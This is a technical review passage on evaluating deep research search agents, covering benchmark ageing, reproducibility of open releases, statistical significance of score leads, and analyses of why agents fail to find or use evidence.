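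Fixed collections also age. The answers in BrowseComp-Plus will still match its documents, but newer models have trained on newer data and may remember more of the answers. The subtitle of *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) raises the possibility that search agents are "Just Verifying What They Already Know". Researchers can test for this by turning off the search tool. When Wang and colleagues did this on MedMCQA, Tongyi DeepResearch scored 72% without search and 87% with it, so most of its score didn't depend on search.

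A team can slow this ageing by releasing a new, numbered version of its collection every year and keeping the old ones available. Tests on each version would still be repeatable, and recent versions could include recent events. This would take considerable work, since BrowseComp-Plus required 400 hours of checking, although better models could now do more of the checking.

*DRBench* (2025), from the software company ServiceNow and several universities, has agents search both the live web and a fixed set of invented company files, including emails, chats and spreadsheets. To reduce drift, the team took the public facts only from dated journal and industry pages that it expected to remain stable. This design keeps some of the realism of live search, but the pages can still disappear, and agents may find pages that the team never checked.

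A fixed collection is the better main test for comparing training methods, because drift and leaks on the live web can easily be as large as the difference being measured. Showing that an agent is ready for use also requires a live test, with the competing agents tested in the same week. If the two tests disagree, as they do for OpenResearcher, the reason is worth investigating, and averaging the scores would hide the disagreement.

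### Reports without a single answer

A fixed collection helps less when the agent has to write a report. Two good reports on the same question can use different evidence and reach different conclusions, and their grades depend on the rubric's criteria.

*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), by a team at the electronics company OPPO, uses the 100 tasks in DeepResearch Bench. The team had experts make the instructions more detailed, added 419 checklist items, and graded the same agents on both their checklist results and the overall quality of their reports.

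| Agent | Report quality | Checklist items passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 51.0 | 63.0 |
| OpenAI o3 Deep Research | 46.3 | 57.5 |
| MiroFlow, in English | 42.2 | 72.2 |
| MiroFlow, in Chinese | 41.3 | 54.8 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 30.1 | 67.5 |

Tongyi DeepResearch had the lowest quality score in the study but the second-highest checklist score. An agent can evidently include the required points in a report that a judge model rates as poor. The checklist score for MiroFlow, an agent framework from MiroMind, also varied by 17 points depending on the language of the task, while its quality score hardly changed. Each task's checklist has only three to five items, so it covers a small part of what makes a report useful.

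Rubrics are more dependable when they refer to known facts. DRBench plants relevant facts and distractors in its company files, then checks which appear in the report. Its 100 tasks contain 1,093 such facts. DR3-Eval similarly checks whether a report includes the evidence from its supporting pages. This makes part of the grade nearly as objective as a short-answer test, although a good point that the designers didn't think of earns no credit. Separate scores for accuracy, citations and depth are more informative than one overall grade, because readers can decide which matter to them.

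Citations are another problem in live report tests, because a judge that checks a cited page months later may find that it has changed and mark down a claim that was correct when the agent made it. Saving each page as the agent reads it avoids this with little overhead.

### Where the strongest models stand

BrowseComp no longer separates the strongest models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for that model, gave it a score of 91.5%, with 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Steel.dev, which maintains a leaderboard of published results, listed these among the leading systems in October:

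| System | BrowseComp | Set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 93.3 | Several agents working together |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 92.2 | Four agents in parallel |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5 | Single agent |
| Kimi K3 | 91.2 | Single agent, open weights |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8 | Single agent |
| AREX-2 | 84.0 | 27B model, open weights, up to 1,500 turns |

Differences in set-up now affect scores more than differences between the leading models. Claude Mythos 5 scores 88.0% as a single agent and more than five points higher when working in a team, while the three leading single agents in the table are within one point of each other. The search service adds further uncertainty. OpenRouter (2026), a company that sells access to many models, tested four models with four search services in August. Its best result was 89.0% for Claude Opus 5 with Perplexity's search, with a 95% confidence interval of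 86.2% to 91.3%. That interval includes the published single-agent scores of several competitors.

BrowseComp still distinguishes between smaller open agents. The Wizwand list from April 2026 lists AgentCPM-Explore at 24.1% and DeepSeek-V3.2 at 67.6%. But the test may not stay difficult for open projects much longer. AREX-2, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released in September, scores nearly twice as high as Tongyi DeepResearch with slightly fewer parameters.

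The highest BrowseComp-Plus score in Wizwand's January 2026 list was 78.4%, for GPT-5 with a retriever from the company Mixedbread. GPT-5 is now well behind the leading models on live BrowseComp, so those models would probably score considerably higher on the fixed version too. Nearly all the questions in the fixed version are answerable, so the leading models could still improve, but the remaining room may be too small to rank them reliably.

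At the other end of the scale, BrowseComp-Plus is too hard to distinguish some very small agents. In *CAFE* (2026), which proposes a way to give search agents feedback during training, a 7B model scored 4.4% before training, 6.8% after SFT and GRPO, and 7.7% when the new method replaced plain GRPO. The last two scores are only seven or eight questions apart. BrowseComp-Plus works best for agents between these extremes, such as OpenResearcher, Tongyi DeepResearch and DR-Tulu2-4B.

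## What must be released and controlled for a result to be repeated?

OffSeeker and OpenResearcher were published within weeks of each other in early 2026. Each described its release as the first fully open one of its kind, but the two releases contained different things. To judge whether anyone can repeat a result, readers need to know which parts of a pipeline are public, what else it depends on, and how much its scores vary by chance.

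### What each project releases

The OpenResearcher and OffSeeker papers each include a table comparing their own release with earlier ones, and each release gets a tick in every column of its own table. Li and colleagues' table for OpenResearcher has columns for weights, trajectories, code and search environment. The table in *OffSeeker* has columns for the question-writing program, training script, weights, questions and trajectories. OffSeeker would lose a tick in OpenResearcher's table because it has no stored search environment, and OpenResearcher would arguably lose one in OffSeeker's because it takes its questions from MiroVerse.

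The table below combines the two comparisons with later announcements. A dash marks an item that these sources don't cover. Some of the older projects may have released more since early 2026.

| Project | Weights | Questions | Recorded runs | Training code | Search environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenResearcher | Yes | About 6,000 | 97,600 | Yes | 14.9 million pages and an index |
| OffSeeker | Yes | 66,000 | 33,000 | Yes | None (live web) |
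| OpenSeeker | Yes | 11,700 | 11,700 | – | None (live web) |
| LiteResearcher | Yes | – | – | Promised | Software promised |
| Search-R1 | Yes | Existing datasets | None | Yes | Wikipedia |
| MiroThinker | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None (live web) |
| ASearcher | Yes | 35,000 | None listed | Yes | – |
| DeepDive | No | 3,200 | 858 | No | – |
| WebSailor | Yes | 20 | None listed | No | – |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | Yes | None listed | None | No | None (live web) |

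OpenResearcher's Hugging Face page also offers its evaluation logs, which few projects publish. OffSeeker's model page provides the weights and describes the rest of the data as being released. Another team's dataset, *SSPO data*, includes a question labelled "deepforge_9715", so at least some of OffSeeker's questions seem to be in use elsewhere.

A component marked as released can still lack something needed to repeat a result. According to its dataset page, the OpenResearcher corpus has three fields per page, for an identifier, the text and the web address. None of them marks the gold documents, so another team that wanted to repeat the experiment without those documents would first have to identify them. For LiteResearcher, Qu and colleagues promised to release the software for the local environment. Without the 32 million pages as well, another team would have to fetch its own and would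 end up with a different corpus.

### Does a partial release count as open?

One argument for calling a partial release open is that it can be very useful. QUEST and LiteResearcher both used example runs generated with Tongyi DeepResearch's weights, although outsiders can't retrain that model. Weights alone also let people use an agent or check its score. Some teams can't publish everything, because their data contains other people's text or came from a model whose owner restricts its use. If only complete releases earned any credit, these teams might publish nothing.

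The argument against calling a model "open" when only its weights are released is that readers take the word to mean they could find out why an agent works. Weights don't show whether the training questions overlapped with the test, or whether a gain came from the data or the algorithm. WebSailor provides a sample of 20 questions, which shows what the data looks like but is far too small to train on.

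Readers can also no longer infer much from the word "open". Du and colleagues call DeepDive "fully open-source", while *OffSeeker* lists neither DeepDive's weights nor its training script as available. Partial releases deserve credit, but a team should name the parts it has released and call an agent "fully open" only if another group could rebuild it from those parts.

### What a "fully open" pipeline still depends on

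Li and colleagues list "zero dependency on proprietary infrastructure" among the advantages of their offline design. This is true of the stage in which the teacher searches the stored pages, but other stages do depend on proprietary infrastructure.

The gold documents were found through Serper, a commercial search service, and the same queries would return a somewhat different set of pages today. Reusing the published corpus avoids this problem, but applying the method to new questions requires a search service again. The same is true of LiteResearcher's corpus.

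The judge model must also be controlled. Li and colleagues describe their measure as "exact-match accuracy", but the closed model GPT-4.1 decides whether each answer is correct. They let it accept a numerical answer "within a small margin of error" but don't specify the margin. If OpenAI retires or changes GPT-4.1, nobody can grade a new run in exactly the same way. The choice of judge matters most on hard tests, where most answers are wrong. A judge that accepted 3% of wrong answers would raise a true BrowseComp score of 26.3 by about two points. OpenResearcher's published logs reduce this risk, because another team can grade the same answers with an open judge and see how many verdicts change. LiteResearcher uses an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, to judge answers during training, so others can keep a copy.

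Pipelines that train agents by imitation also depend on a teacher model. OpenResearcher's teacher, GPT-OSS-120B, can be downloaded and kept. OffSeeker's example runs came from proprietary models on the live web, so nobody can reproduce them once those models are withdrawn. OffSeeker's tests also used DeepSeek-V3.1 to summarise web pages, so repeating the scores of its 8-billion-parameter agent requires a much larger model as well.

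The stored pages raise copyright questions. The metadata for OpenResearcher's corpus gives no licence, although the dataset contains the full text of nearly 15 million web pages. Factiverse, which publishes document collections for fact-checking research, is more cautious with one of its collections, requiring users to request access and agree to comply with each source's terms. It notes that, for one source, document identifiers may be shared but not the text. If publishers later had pages removed from a corpus, copies downloaded before and after would differ. A version number and a list of removed pages would at least let researchers check whether they had used the same collection.

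Finally, a large index needs expensive hardware. OpenResearcher's text takes up 48.6 gigabytes. Its embedding model produces vectors of up to 4,096 numbers, and at that size, with four bytes per number, the vectors for 14.9 million pages take up about 244 gigabytes. Li and colleagues held the index on four 80-gigabyte H100 GPUs. LiteResearcher keeps its vectors on disk but still uses about 200 gigabytes of ordinary memory to speed up searches. A university group can rent such machines, but this adds a cost even though the download is free.

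### Is OpenResearcher deterministic?

Li and colleagues also claim "fully deterministic behavior" and perfect reproducibility across runs. A run depends on both the environment $\mathcal{E}$, which returns the results, and the policy $\pi$, which chooses each action. The claim is essentially right about $\mathcal{E}$, because an exact search returns the same pages each time if the index and the query's embedding are the same.

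It is wrong about $\pi$, because the model chooses its words at random. If the model gives each possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$, the probability of choosing that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. Suppose there are only two possible tokens and their scores differ by 1. At a temperature of 1.0, the model picks the lower-scoring token 27% of the time, while at 0.1 it almost never does. Li and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 both for recording the teacher's runs and for testing the student. For the recordings they wanted the randomness, since they needed 16 different attempts at each question.

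Saving the seeds (the starting points for the random choices) wouldn't guarantee that a run could be repeated exactly. A server processes many runs together, and how it groups them can slightly change the rounding in its calculations, which can occasionally change which token the model picks. If this happened once in 100,000 tokens, a run in which the model wrote 20,000 tokens would have an 18% chance of departing from the original. A different word in one search query can then lead to different pages and a different answer.

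If the environment is fixed, another team can replay a recorded run to test whether its corpus, retriever and tools match the original ones. The team sends the run's tool calls to the published index in order and confirms that each one returns the recorded result. The model does not need to generate the same run again. This check would soon fail on the live web, where results change over time.

### One model with two scores

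OpenResearcher reports a GAIA score of 57.6 for Claude-4-Sonnet, while LiteResearcher reports 68.3 for the same model. OpenResearcher's own score is 64.1, so whether it beats Claude-4-Sonnet depends on which figure is used.

The higher figure is easier to trace. It also appears in *OffSeeker*, among the scores the team copied from other reports. In *From Inertia to Objectivity*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute it to WebExplorer, running with Claude Sonnet 4 on GAIA's 103 text-only questions. They add that the original publication doesn't state how many attempts the model had at each question.

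Li and colleagues give no source for 57.6, but it seems to be a score on the full public GAIA set, which has 165 questions, including some with images and other files. Getting 95 of 165 right gives 57.6%, but no whole number of correct answers out of 103 does. The scores of two other general models in the same comparison also fit 165 questions but not 103: OpenAI's o4-mini at 55.8 (92 correct) and DeepSeek-R1 at 30.3 (50 correct). Kimi-K2's 57.7 fits neither set. A score picked at random would fit 165 questions about one time in six, so three matches are unlikely to be a coincidence.

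The two figures therefore most likely come from different sets of questions, which would make them roughly consistent. At 68.3%, Claude would get about 70 of the 103 text-only questions right, so it would need another 25 of the remaining 62, or 40%, to reach a total of 95. That is plausible for harder questions with images and files. If the sets do differ, OpenResearcher's apparent 6.5-point lead comes from comparing its score on the text-only questions with Claude's on the full set.

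Other agents also have different scores in different papers.

| Agent and test | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4-Sonnet on GAIA | 57.6 (OpenResearcher) | 68.3 (LiteResearcher, OffSeeker) |
| DeepMiner-32B on BrowseComp | 21.2 (OpenResearcher) | 33.5 (LiteResearcher) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 on BrowseComp | 40.1 (OffSeeker) | 67.6 (LiteResearcher) |
| WebExplorer-8B on Humanity's Last Exam | 12.4 (OffSeeker) | 17.3 (LiteResearcher) |

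The gaps between reported scores for DeepMiner and DeepSeek are too large to be chance. They could come from different model versions sharing one name or from different ways of managing the context window. OpenResearcher's score of 26.3 is higher than one of the DeepMiner scores and lower than the other. LiteResearcher and OffSeeker report matching GAIA and xbench scores for DeepSeek-V3.2, but their BrowseComp scores for it differ by 27.5 points, so a single table row may combine results from different versions.

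A model's name also doesn't fully describe what a team tested. Claude Sonnet 4 scores 12.2 on BrowseComp with WebExplorer's framework and 25.0 with Zhang and colleagues' framework, though the second score comes from a random sample of 200 questions. Zhang and colleagues' framework evaluates search results and proposed answers separately from the agent's earlier reasoning, to keep the agent from continuing a bad line of search.

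Copying a baseline score from another paper saves money and avoids the suspicion that a team ran competing systems badly. But the score depends on the other team's tools, judge and choice of questions, and these details tend to get lost as later papers copy the score again. Zhang and colleagues reduce this problem by marking which baselines they ran themselves and which used the text-only questions. Their comparison still puts scores from sets of 103 and 165 questions in the same column.

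### How large must a lead be?

The standard error of a score estimates how far it would typically move if the test had drawn a different set of similar questions. For accuracy $p$ on $n$ questions, it is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About 95% of the time, the true accuracy lies within 1.96 standard errors of the score. For OpenResearcher's 64.1% on GAIA, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.641 \times 0.359 / 103}$, or 4.7 points.

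| Result | Questions | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenResearcher on xbench, 65.0 | 100 | 4.8 | 55.7–74.3 |
| OpenResearcher on GAIA, 64.1 | 103 | 4.7 | 54.8–73.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues' 8B model on WebWalkerQA, 59.0 | 200 | 3.5 | 52.2–65.8 |
| LiteResearcher on BrowseComp, 27.5 | 400 | 2.2 | 23.1–31.9 |
| OpenResearcher on BrowseComp-Plus, 54.8 | 830 | 1.7 | 51.4–58.2 |
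| OpenResearcher on BrowseComp, 26.3 | 1,266 | 1.2 | 23.9–28.7 |

Qu and colleagues say that LiteResearcher, a 4B agent, surpasses Tongyi DeepResearch, a 30B agent, on GAIA by 71.3 to 70.9. That lead amounts to less than half a question. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is 6.3 points, and the 95% interval for the lead runs from about −12 to +13. Distinguishing a 0.4-point lead from chance would take around 99,000 questions per agent. It is reasonable to say that LiteResearcher matched the larger agent on this test, which is impressive, but the scores are not evidence that it did better.

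OpenResearcher leads Tongyi DeepResearch by 10.3 points on BrowseComp-Plus, more than four times the lead's standard error of 2.4 points. Chance isn't a plausible explanation for the lead, but differences in tools or retrievers could be.

When two agents answer the same questions, researchers can compare them more precisely by looking only at the questions that only one of them got right. If there were 20 such questions among GAIA's 103, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.3 points instead of 6.3. This method requires each agent's result on every question, which is another reason to publish evaluation logs.

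The same method gives a minimum for a meaningful lead. If two equally good agents disagree on five questions, all five will favour the same agent 6% of the time by chance. For six questions, the figure is 3%. So with one run per agent, a lead of five questions or fewer cannot be significant at the usual 5% level, even if every disagreement favours the leading agent. This applies to any lead below 5.8 points on GAIA or below 6 points on xbench.

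*OffSeeker* states that all improvements over baseline models are significant at this level. But the gains from DPO on GAIA and xbench, and OffSeeker's four-question lead over WebExplorer-8B on GAIA, are too small for single runs to support that claim. The paper doesn't describe repeated runs or name the statistical test used.

### Samples, repeated runs and chosen checkpoints

Testing on a random sample is a sensible way to save money, but it makes the score less precise. Zhang and colleagues tested their agents on 200 questions each from WebWalkerQA, BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH, which they say is consistent with most of their baselines. Two teams that each draw their own 200 questions are effectively giving different tests. Publishing the list of questions is easy and lets the next team use the same ones.

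A score can also change when the same agent repeats the same questions. OpenResearcher's teacher, for example, answered about half of its training questions correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. If a test had the same share of these mixed questions, with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, the score's standard deviation between runs would be about 2.8 points on GAIA and 1.0 on BrowseComp-Plus. Two GAIA runs by the same agent would typically differ by about four points. These are rough estimates because the share of mixed questions depends on the agent and the test.

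Averaging several runs reduces this variation. LiteResearcher's scores seem to be averages, because no single run on 103 questions can give 71.3%, and its GAIA score after SFT, 55.58%, matches 229 correct answers over four runs. Qu and colleagues don't mention repeated runs when describing their tests. Averaging four runs would halve the run-to-run variation but wouldn't remove the uncertainty from having only 103 questions.

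Training results also vary by chance. Du and colleagues state that OpenSeeker's result comes from a single training run. Most teams can't afford several full runs, but training a smaller model three times would give some idea of how much the results vary.

The choice of checkpoint can make a score too high. Qu and colleagues tracked GAIA accuracy throughout training and used it to compare training methods, but they don't explain how they chose the final checkpoint. A team that picks its final checkpoint by GAIA score will tend to pick one that scored well partly by luck. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of two points, the highest score will be about three points too high on average. The safest approach is to choose the checkpoint on one set of questions and report its score on another.

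Settings can also determine which agent scores higher. Qu and colleagues report that LiteResearcher beats AgentCPM-Explore, the 4B agent trained on the live web, on all eight tests. On the two versions of BrowseComp, LiteResearcher leads only when a second model condenses its earlier steps. Without the second model, it scores 20.3 and 28.4, compared with 24.1 and 29.1 for AgentCPM-Explore.

### Repeating other teams' work

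OffSeeker ran its own tests on WebExplorer-8B's public weights, so its scores can be compared with those reported elsewhere.

| Test | WebExplorer-8B, as listed by Qu and colleagues | WebExplorer-8B, run by the OffSeeker team | OffSeeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 50.0 | 47.6 | 51.5 |
| BrowseComp | 15.7 | 14.6 | 12.8 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 32.0 | 31.8 | 26.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 17.3 | 12.4 | 13.8 |
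| xbench-DeepSearch | 53.7 | 53.0 | 49.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 62.7 | 58.0 | 61.7 |

The outside run broadly confirms WebExplorer's ability, but all six scores are lower than the original ones. Four of the differences are small. The other two matter because OffSeeker beats WebExplorer-8B on Humanity's Last Exam and WebWalkerQA only if we use the WebExplorer-8B scores reported in OffSeeker. Those scores may well give the fairer comparison, since both agents presumably used the same tools and judge, but a team knows its own agent best and may run a rival's with unsuitable settings. Reporting both sets of scores would let readers see how much the comparison depends on which set is used.

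NVIDIA rebuilt part of OpenResearcher's pipeline but didn't train a student on the results. It changed the questions, the teacher and the documents, using 50,000 FineWeb pages as distractors. It also searched with BM25, which it describes as OpenResearcher's method, although OpenResearcher used a dense retriever. NVIDIA's work therefore tests the general approach but can't confirm OpenResearcher's scores.

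The link between wrong answers and more tool calls did carry over. In OpenResearcher's data, runs that ended in a wrong answer had nearly twice as many tool calls as correct ones. In NVIDIA's, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 28.4 calls in wrong runs and 12.8 in correct ones, and Nemotron-3-Nano averaged 14.8 and 9.0. The pattern is more convincing because it appeared with different models, questions and retrievers.

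NVIDIA's results also show why teams should explain how they count unfinished runs. NVIDIA reports accuracies of 75% for Claude and 52% for Nemotron, excluding unfinished runs. Counting those runs as failures lowers the figures to 64% and 50% and narrows the gap between the models from 22 points to 14.

A team that repeats a published experiment must also say which version of the paper it followed. NVIDIA quotes an ablation from OpenResearcher's appendix in which GPT-OSS-120B scored 56.0% with BrowseComp-Plus's own corpus, 31.2% with FineWeb pages and gold documents, and 0.71% with FineWeb pages alone. The current version of the paper has a different corpus experiment, in which a student trained without gold documents scores 6.35%. A reference to "OpenResearcher's corpus ablation" could therefore mean either experiment.

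### A reporting checklist

A team that publishes a score for a deep research agent should report:

- the exact checkpoint, and how the team chose it
- the test questions, with a list of identifiers if the team used a sample
- the search service or retriever, the page reader, the tools, and the dates of any live tests
- the limits on turns and tokens, the temperature, and any method of condensing or clearing the context
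- the judge model's version and instructions, with the agent's answers so that others can grade them again
- the number of training runs and test runs, the standard error, and how unfinished runs count
- the source of every baseline, its test set, and whether the team ran it or copied it
- which parts of the pipeline are public, under what licence, and which outside services it still needs

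## What recorded runs show about reliability

An accuracy score is the share of questions an agent answers correctly. Someone who relies on the agent also needs to know whether it would answer the same question correctly every time (consistency) and whether its stated confidence matches its accuracy (calibration). If an agent is well calibrated, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

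Two agents with 70% accuracy can differ greatly in consistency and calibration. One might always solve the same 70% of questions and report low confidence on the rest. The other might have a 70% chance of solving each question and report 95% confidence every time. The first is much safer to use because its user knows which answers to check.

### Failures cluster on certain questions

OpenResearcher's teacher model attempted each training question 16 times, so its 97,000 runs are good evidence on consistency. The model succeeded in 56.7% of those runs. That figure excludes the attempts that Li and colleagues discarded, so the success rate over all attempts was probably somewhat lower.

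The teacher solved 79.2% of the questions at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16), which leaves roughly 1,250 of about 6,000 that it never solved. If every question were equally hard and each attempt had an independent 56.7% chance of success, the chance of failing all 16 attempts would be $0.433^{16}$, or about one in 650,000, and pass@16 would be almost exactly 100%.

The failures therefore cluster on certain questions. In a simple model based on the teacher's record, the teacher never solves 20% of the questions, always solves 30%, and has success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1 on the rest. This gives a pass@1 of 55% and a pass@16 of 77%, both close to the real figures.

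### What retrying and voting can achieve

Retrying helps most on the middle half of the questions, where a failed attempt is a weak predictor of how the next one will go. On the hardest fifth, retrying mainly uses more compute with little benefit. Even when retrying produces a right answer, the user still has to recognise it among the wrong ones.

Voting can select an answer from several attempts without an answer key. If an agent has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, a majority of five attempts will be right 84% of the time. At a 30% chance, the majority will be right only 16% of the time. Voting therefore improves results on easier questions and worsens them on harder ones. In the simple model above, the two effects cancel, so a strict majority vote over many attempts would make the agent more consistent, but it would still be right on about 55% of questions.

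Choosing the most common answer can work better than requiring a majority. If four of ten attempts name the right singer and the other six each name a different person, the right singer is still the most common answer. This depends on the wrong answers being scattered, and it fails when a misleading clue leads most attempts to the same wrong person.

A different agent may succeed where the first one keeps failing. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu and Zhu (2026) ran six open-weight models on BrowseComp-Plus with the same tools and retriever. GLM 5.1, the most accurate, answered 74.1% correctly, and Kimi K2.6 answered 69.2%. Kimi solved 68 questions that GLM missed, so at least one of the two was right on about 82%, though reaching that accuracy would require a way to pick the correct answer when they disagree.

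### Failing to find the evidence or failing to use it

A wrong answer can mean that the agent never found the right page, or that it found the page and misused it. Li and colleagues report results from a set of BrowseComp-Plus runs that help separate these two causes. The agent answered correctly in 86.7% of the runs where it opened at least one gold document, and in 7.9% of the 303 runs where it opened none.

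Li and colleagues don't say how many runs the set contains, but one run for each of the test's 830 questions fits their numbers well. In that case, 527 runs (63%) would have opened a gold document. Those runs would have produced 457 correct answers and the rest 24, so 95.0% of the 481 correct answers would have come from runs that opened a gold document, which matches the percentage they report.

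They also report that a gold document appeared in the search results in 99.4% of correct runs, which would be 478 runs. Of all the runs in which one appeared, 61.8% ended correctly. A gold document therefore appeared in 478 / 0.618 = 773 runs, or 93% of the total. If the agent opened only documents that had appeared in its results, the runs divide as follows.

| Gold documents | Runs | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy |
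|---|---|---|---|---|
| None appeared in the results | 57 | 3 | 54 | 5% |
| At least one appeared, but the agent opened none | 246 | 21 | 225 | 9% |
| The agent opened at least one | 527 | 457 | 70 | 87% |

By these figures, in nearly two-thirds of the runs with wrong answers, a gold document appeared and the agent passed it over. The total implies an accuracy of 58%, which matches neither the student's 54.8% nor the teacher's 62.2%, so it is unclear which model and settings produced the runs.

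Li and colleagues conclude instead, from the teacher's training runs, that the bottleneck is writing good queries and that moving around within documents matters less. Failed runs averaged 71.7 tool calls and successful ones 38.4. Searches accounted for about 80% of the extra calls, averaging 48.7 in failed runs and 22.1 in successful ones. Page openings differed less, averaging 19.6 in failed runs and 13.4 in successful ones.

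The two accounts can be reconciled. A poor query may return the right page in ninth place, with an excerpt that omits the crucial fact. The table above counts this as a page the agent passed over, but a better query would have put the page first. OpenResearcher's training corpus is also about 150 times the size of the BrowseComp-Plus collection, so gold documents were probably much harder to find in the training runs.

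Liu and Zhu's results show how much the split between pages never found and pages passed over depends on the search tool. When their agent ran on GPT-OSS-120B, OpenResearcher's teacher model, a gold document appeared in the search results for only about 60% of questions. For five of their six agents, 52% to 64% of errors came on questions where no gold document ever appeared. Their search tool returned five results at a time and OpenResearcher's returned ten, so a page ranked eighth would count as never found in Liu and Zhu's runs but as passed over in OpenResearcher's.

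With an even deeper search tool, nearly all the difference between agents arises after retrieval. In *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) retrieved up to 1,000 documents per query and let the agent page through them. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 both retrieved about 95% of the gold documents, but Haiku answered 54.8% of questions correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 83.1%. Haiku looked at excerpts from 60% of the gold documents, compared with 73% for GPT-5.5.

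Other studies find problems both in how agents search and in how they use the evidence they find. *QREF* (2026) examined 1,992 batches of queries from the open agent WebSailor and found at least one fault, such as vague or redundant queries, in 47% of the batches. With faults this common, successful runs probably contain many of them too, so their frequency alone doesn't show that they cause most failures. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean browsing test, attributes many failures to mistakes the agent makes after it has the evidence, such as settling on a candidate who fits only some of the clues.

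### Are the questions simply harder?

Making an agent open the right page would not necessarily raise its accuracy by 79 points, the gap between 86.7% and 7.9%. Some questions have evidence that is hard both to find and to interpret, and an agent may open the right page because it already suspects the answer.

Liu and Zhu control for question difficulty by comparing different agents on the same question. On 366 questions, some agents retrieved a gold document and others didn't. Accuracy was 73.8% for the agents that retrieved one and 2.2% for the others. This is strong evidence that retrieval matters even when the question is the same.

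Agents that find more evidence may also reason better, and comparing different agents doesn't control for this. In Liu and Zhu's statistical analysis, the amount of gold evidence retrieved accounts for 56–60% of each stronger agent's advantage over GPT-OSS-120B. OpenResearcher's data allows a stricter test because it includes 16 attempts by one model at each question. A researcher could identify the gold documents in the released corpus, then take the questions that the model answered correctly in only some attempts and compare the attempts that opened a gold document with those that didn't.

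When agents answering the same question disagreed about the evidence, the correct ones made 14 fewer searches on average. Across all six agents, wrong runs were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as correct ones, but they found their last piece of new evidence only slightly later, so most of the extra searching turned up nothing new. A long run is therefore a useful warning that the answer may be wrong, but cutting it short wouldn't make the answer right.

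Liu and Zhu repeated part of the study on the live web, with four agents and 200 BrowseComp questions. Agents that gathered sufficient evidence again did better, and the number of tool calls was nearly unrelated to accuracy. A judge model decided whether the evidence was sufficient, so these results provide weaker support than those based on the human labels in BrowseComp-Plus.

### Three runs that failed

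Li and colleagues describe three of their student model's failures in detail.

In the first, the agent had to name an artist from five clues, including a song shortlisted as a US presidential candidate's campaign song. The answer was KT Tunstall. At turn 12 the agent opened an ABC News report on Hillary Clinton's campaign-song contest, which listed Tunstall's "Suddenly I See", and at turn 13 it repeated the title in its reasoning. Its next search returned the contest's winner, Céline Dion. The agent then spent 77 turns trying to make Dion fit the other clues. It acknowledged that one clue didn't match, but answered "Céline Dion" with 92% confidence and claimed that she had only one Grammy nomination. (She has won several Grammys.)

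In the second failed run, the agent had to identify a monument from its distance to a nursing home, a waste facility and a pub. For 71 turns it wrote things like "Search again" without calling the search tool. It made its only search at turn 72, found nothing useful, made no calls in the next 28 turns, and ended with no answer. This is the easiest of the three failures to prevent, because a program could detect several turns without a tool call and restart the run.

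In the third run, the agent searched 64 times for a musician and never opened a page. The correct answer was Gyedu-Blay Ambolley, a Ghanaian highlife artist. The agent considered J. Cole, Paul Simon and others, then chose Tyler, The Creator, with 55% confidence, and invented a 35th album to make him fit. Li and colleagues blame the failure on not opening pages, but the first query was already poor. The clue mentioned a Grammy winner who died between 2000 and 2007, and the agent guessed that this was George Harrison and searched for interviews about him.

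This kind of guess is common. *LiveBrowseComp* traces the origin of each query in search runs on BrowseComp-Plus and finds that most come from the agents' own ideas and few from the pages they have retrieved. After retrieving a passage that supports the answer, agents also often fail to use it within the next three rounds.

The Céline Dion run suggests that an agent can also stick with an idea because it has already acted on it. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 245 sets of irrelevant search results, for which the right move was to search again. They presented the same results to the models in two ways, as the output of the model's own query and as outside information. The models were significantly more likely to fail to reject the results when the query was their own. Since only the authorship changed, this is good evidence of a bias, which they call inertia bias. The finding also supports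 checking an answer in a fresh context, without the history that led to it.

Stronger agents make similar mistakes. GLM 5.1 had to name the official bird of a state that borders a region of a neighbouring country. It chose Uttarakhand in India, interpreted every other clue to fit, and answered "Himalayan Monal". The correct answer was the Mountain Bluebird, the state bird of Idaho.

### Are newer models more consistent?

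Researchers usually report an agent's accuracy from a single run, which can't show whether it would succeed again. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on tasks from GAIA and τ-bench, a customer service simulation, with five attempts per task. They scored each task $(2s-1)^2$, where $s$ is the share of attempts that succeed, and averaged these scores to measure the agent's consistency. A task scores 1 if all attempts succeed or all fail, and 0 if exactly half succeed. Four successes out of five give $(1.6-1)^2$, or 0.36.

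An agent that always fails gets a perfect consistency score, so the score means little without accuracy. Under the simple model of OpenResearcher's teacher, the teacher would score about 0.67, and 0.20 of that would come from questions it never solves. The score also depends on the number of runs. An agent with an even chance on every task would average 0.2 over five runs instead of 0, because five runs can't split evenly and are often lopsided by chance.

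Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency across all the models. Over the 24 months of releases they covered, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability, which combines consistency with other measures, improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models' runs vary more because these models have more ways to approach a task. The study used one agent program for each test, so a different program might produce a different pattern.

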